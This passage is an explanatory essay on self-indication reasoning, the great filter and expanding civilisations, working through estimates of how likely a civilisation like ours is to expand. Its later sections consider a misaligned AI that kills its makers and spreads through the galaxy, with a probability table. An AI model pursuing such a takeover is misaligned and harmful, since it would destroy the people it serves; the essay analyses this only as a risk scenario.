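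If a perfect search of the whole sky found no expanders, it would undo the shift towards the slower speed and return you to even odds, because slow expanders would have stayed in view for a long time. An imperfect search that found none would undo only part of the shift. If you expected the search to detect half of the visible expanders and it detected none, you would be about 63% sure of the slower speed.

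The same search would not restore the original estimate of q. The number of expanders in view depends on γ multiplied by q, so finding none could mean that civilisations like ours are rare, and it wouldn't make any one of them more likely to expand. We would remain pessimistic about our own chances until humans started to expand. That would restore the original estimate, but we would no longer need it to predict whether we will expand.

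Olson and Ord argue that SIA should make us more pessimistic about our survival, even though a civilisation could fail to expand for a harmless reason, such as preferring to stay at home. If every civilisation must meet several independent conditions to expand, such as surviving its own technology and then wanting to leave, SIA lowers the estimated chance of meeting each one. Someone who was already sure that nearly all civilisations survive would have little to revise, but most people aren't that sure.

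### A late filter, and what it implies about AI

Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, reached a similar conclusion without a model of expansion between galaxies. For example, a silent galaxy with a billion suitable planets could have two explanations. In the first, life reaches our stage on only a thousand planets. In the second, it does so on a hundred million, but almost all of those civilisations fail soon afterwards. Under SIA, the odds of the second explanation relative to the first rise by a factor of 100,000, because it contains 100,000 times as many civilisations in our position. Grace concludes that much of the great filter probably lies ahead of us.

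Hanson, who proposed the great filter, wrote in *Very Bad News* that he was drastically increasing his estimate of existential risk because of this. Switching to another rule may not help. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Katja Grace*, her thesis found that SSA and SIA basically agree that future filter steps are larger than we would otherwise think.

*SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's argument ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and a filter that lets civilisations through only after a certain date would look different from one that stays the same over time. This is a good objection to the simple version of the argument, but Olson and Ord include our date in their calculation and still find that SIA lowers q.

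Simulations are a more serious difficulty for the doomsday conclusion. A commenter on *Very Bad News* reports that Shulman and Bostrom largely dismiss it because the same reasoning, followed through, implies that we live in a simulation. One advanced civilisation could simulate far more people in our position than ever lived on real planets. SIA would then favour a universe in which at least one civilisation got past the filter and ran such simulations.

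An AI that killed its makers could still count as getting past the filter. Olson includes an "accidental AI catastrophe" among the ways that expansion could start. Hanson and colleagues define grabby civilisations by what they do, so a machine that had killed its makers would qualify. Olson and Ord don't discuss AI successors, but they too define q by expansion. A misaligned superintelligence that spread to other galaxies would therefore count as a success in their formula, even if every human were dead. A machine that colonised the galaxy would also have passed Grace's filter.

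This reasoning therefore raises the estimated risk of disaster in general but lowers the estimated risk from an AI that goes on to expand. If civilisations like ours often built such machines, the machines would have taken much of the empty space in which others like us could appear. Suppose you give equal weight to two views of what happens to civilisations at our stage. On the first, 30% expand under their own control, 50% build an AI that kills them and expands, and 20% never produce an expander. On the second, the figures are 5%, 5% and 90%. The share that produce an expander, q, is 80% on the first view and 10% on the second, so dividing by q makes the second eight times as likely as the first.

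| What happens to a civilisation like ours | Before applying SIA | After applying SIA |
|---|---|---|
| It expands under its own control | 17.5% | 8% |
| An AI kills it and expands | 27.5% | 10% |
| Nothing expands | 55% | 82% |

The chance of an AI that kills everyone and spreads falls by almost two-thirds, but the chance of a good future in space also falls by more than half. Most of the probability moves to the last row, which includes nuclear war, plagues, people who never spread into space, and an AI that kills everyone but never leaves the solar system. Such an AI would leave other galaxies as empty as a nuclear war would, so SIA gives us no reason to think it unlikely.
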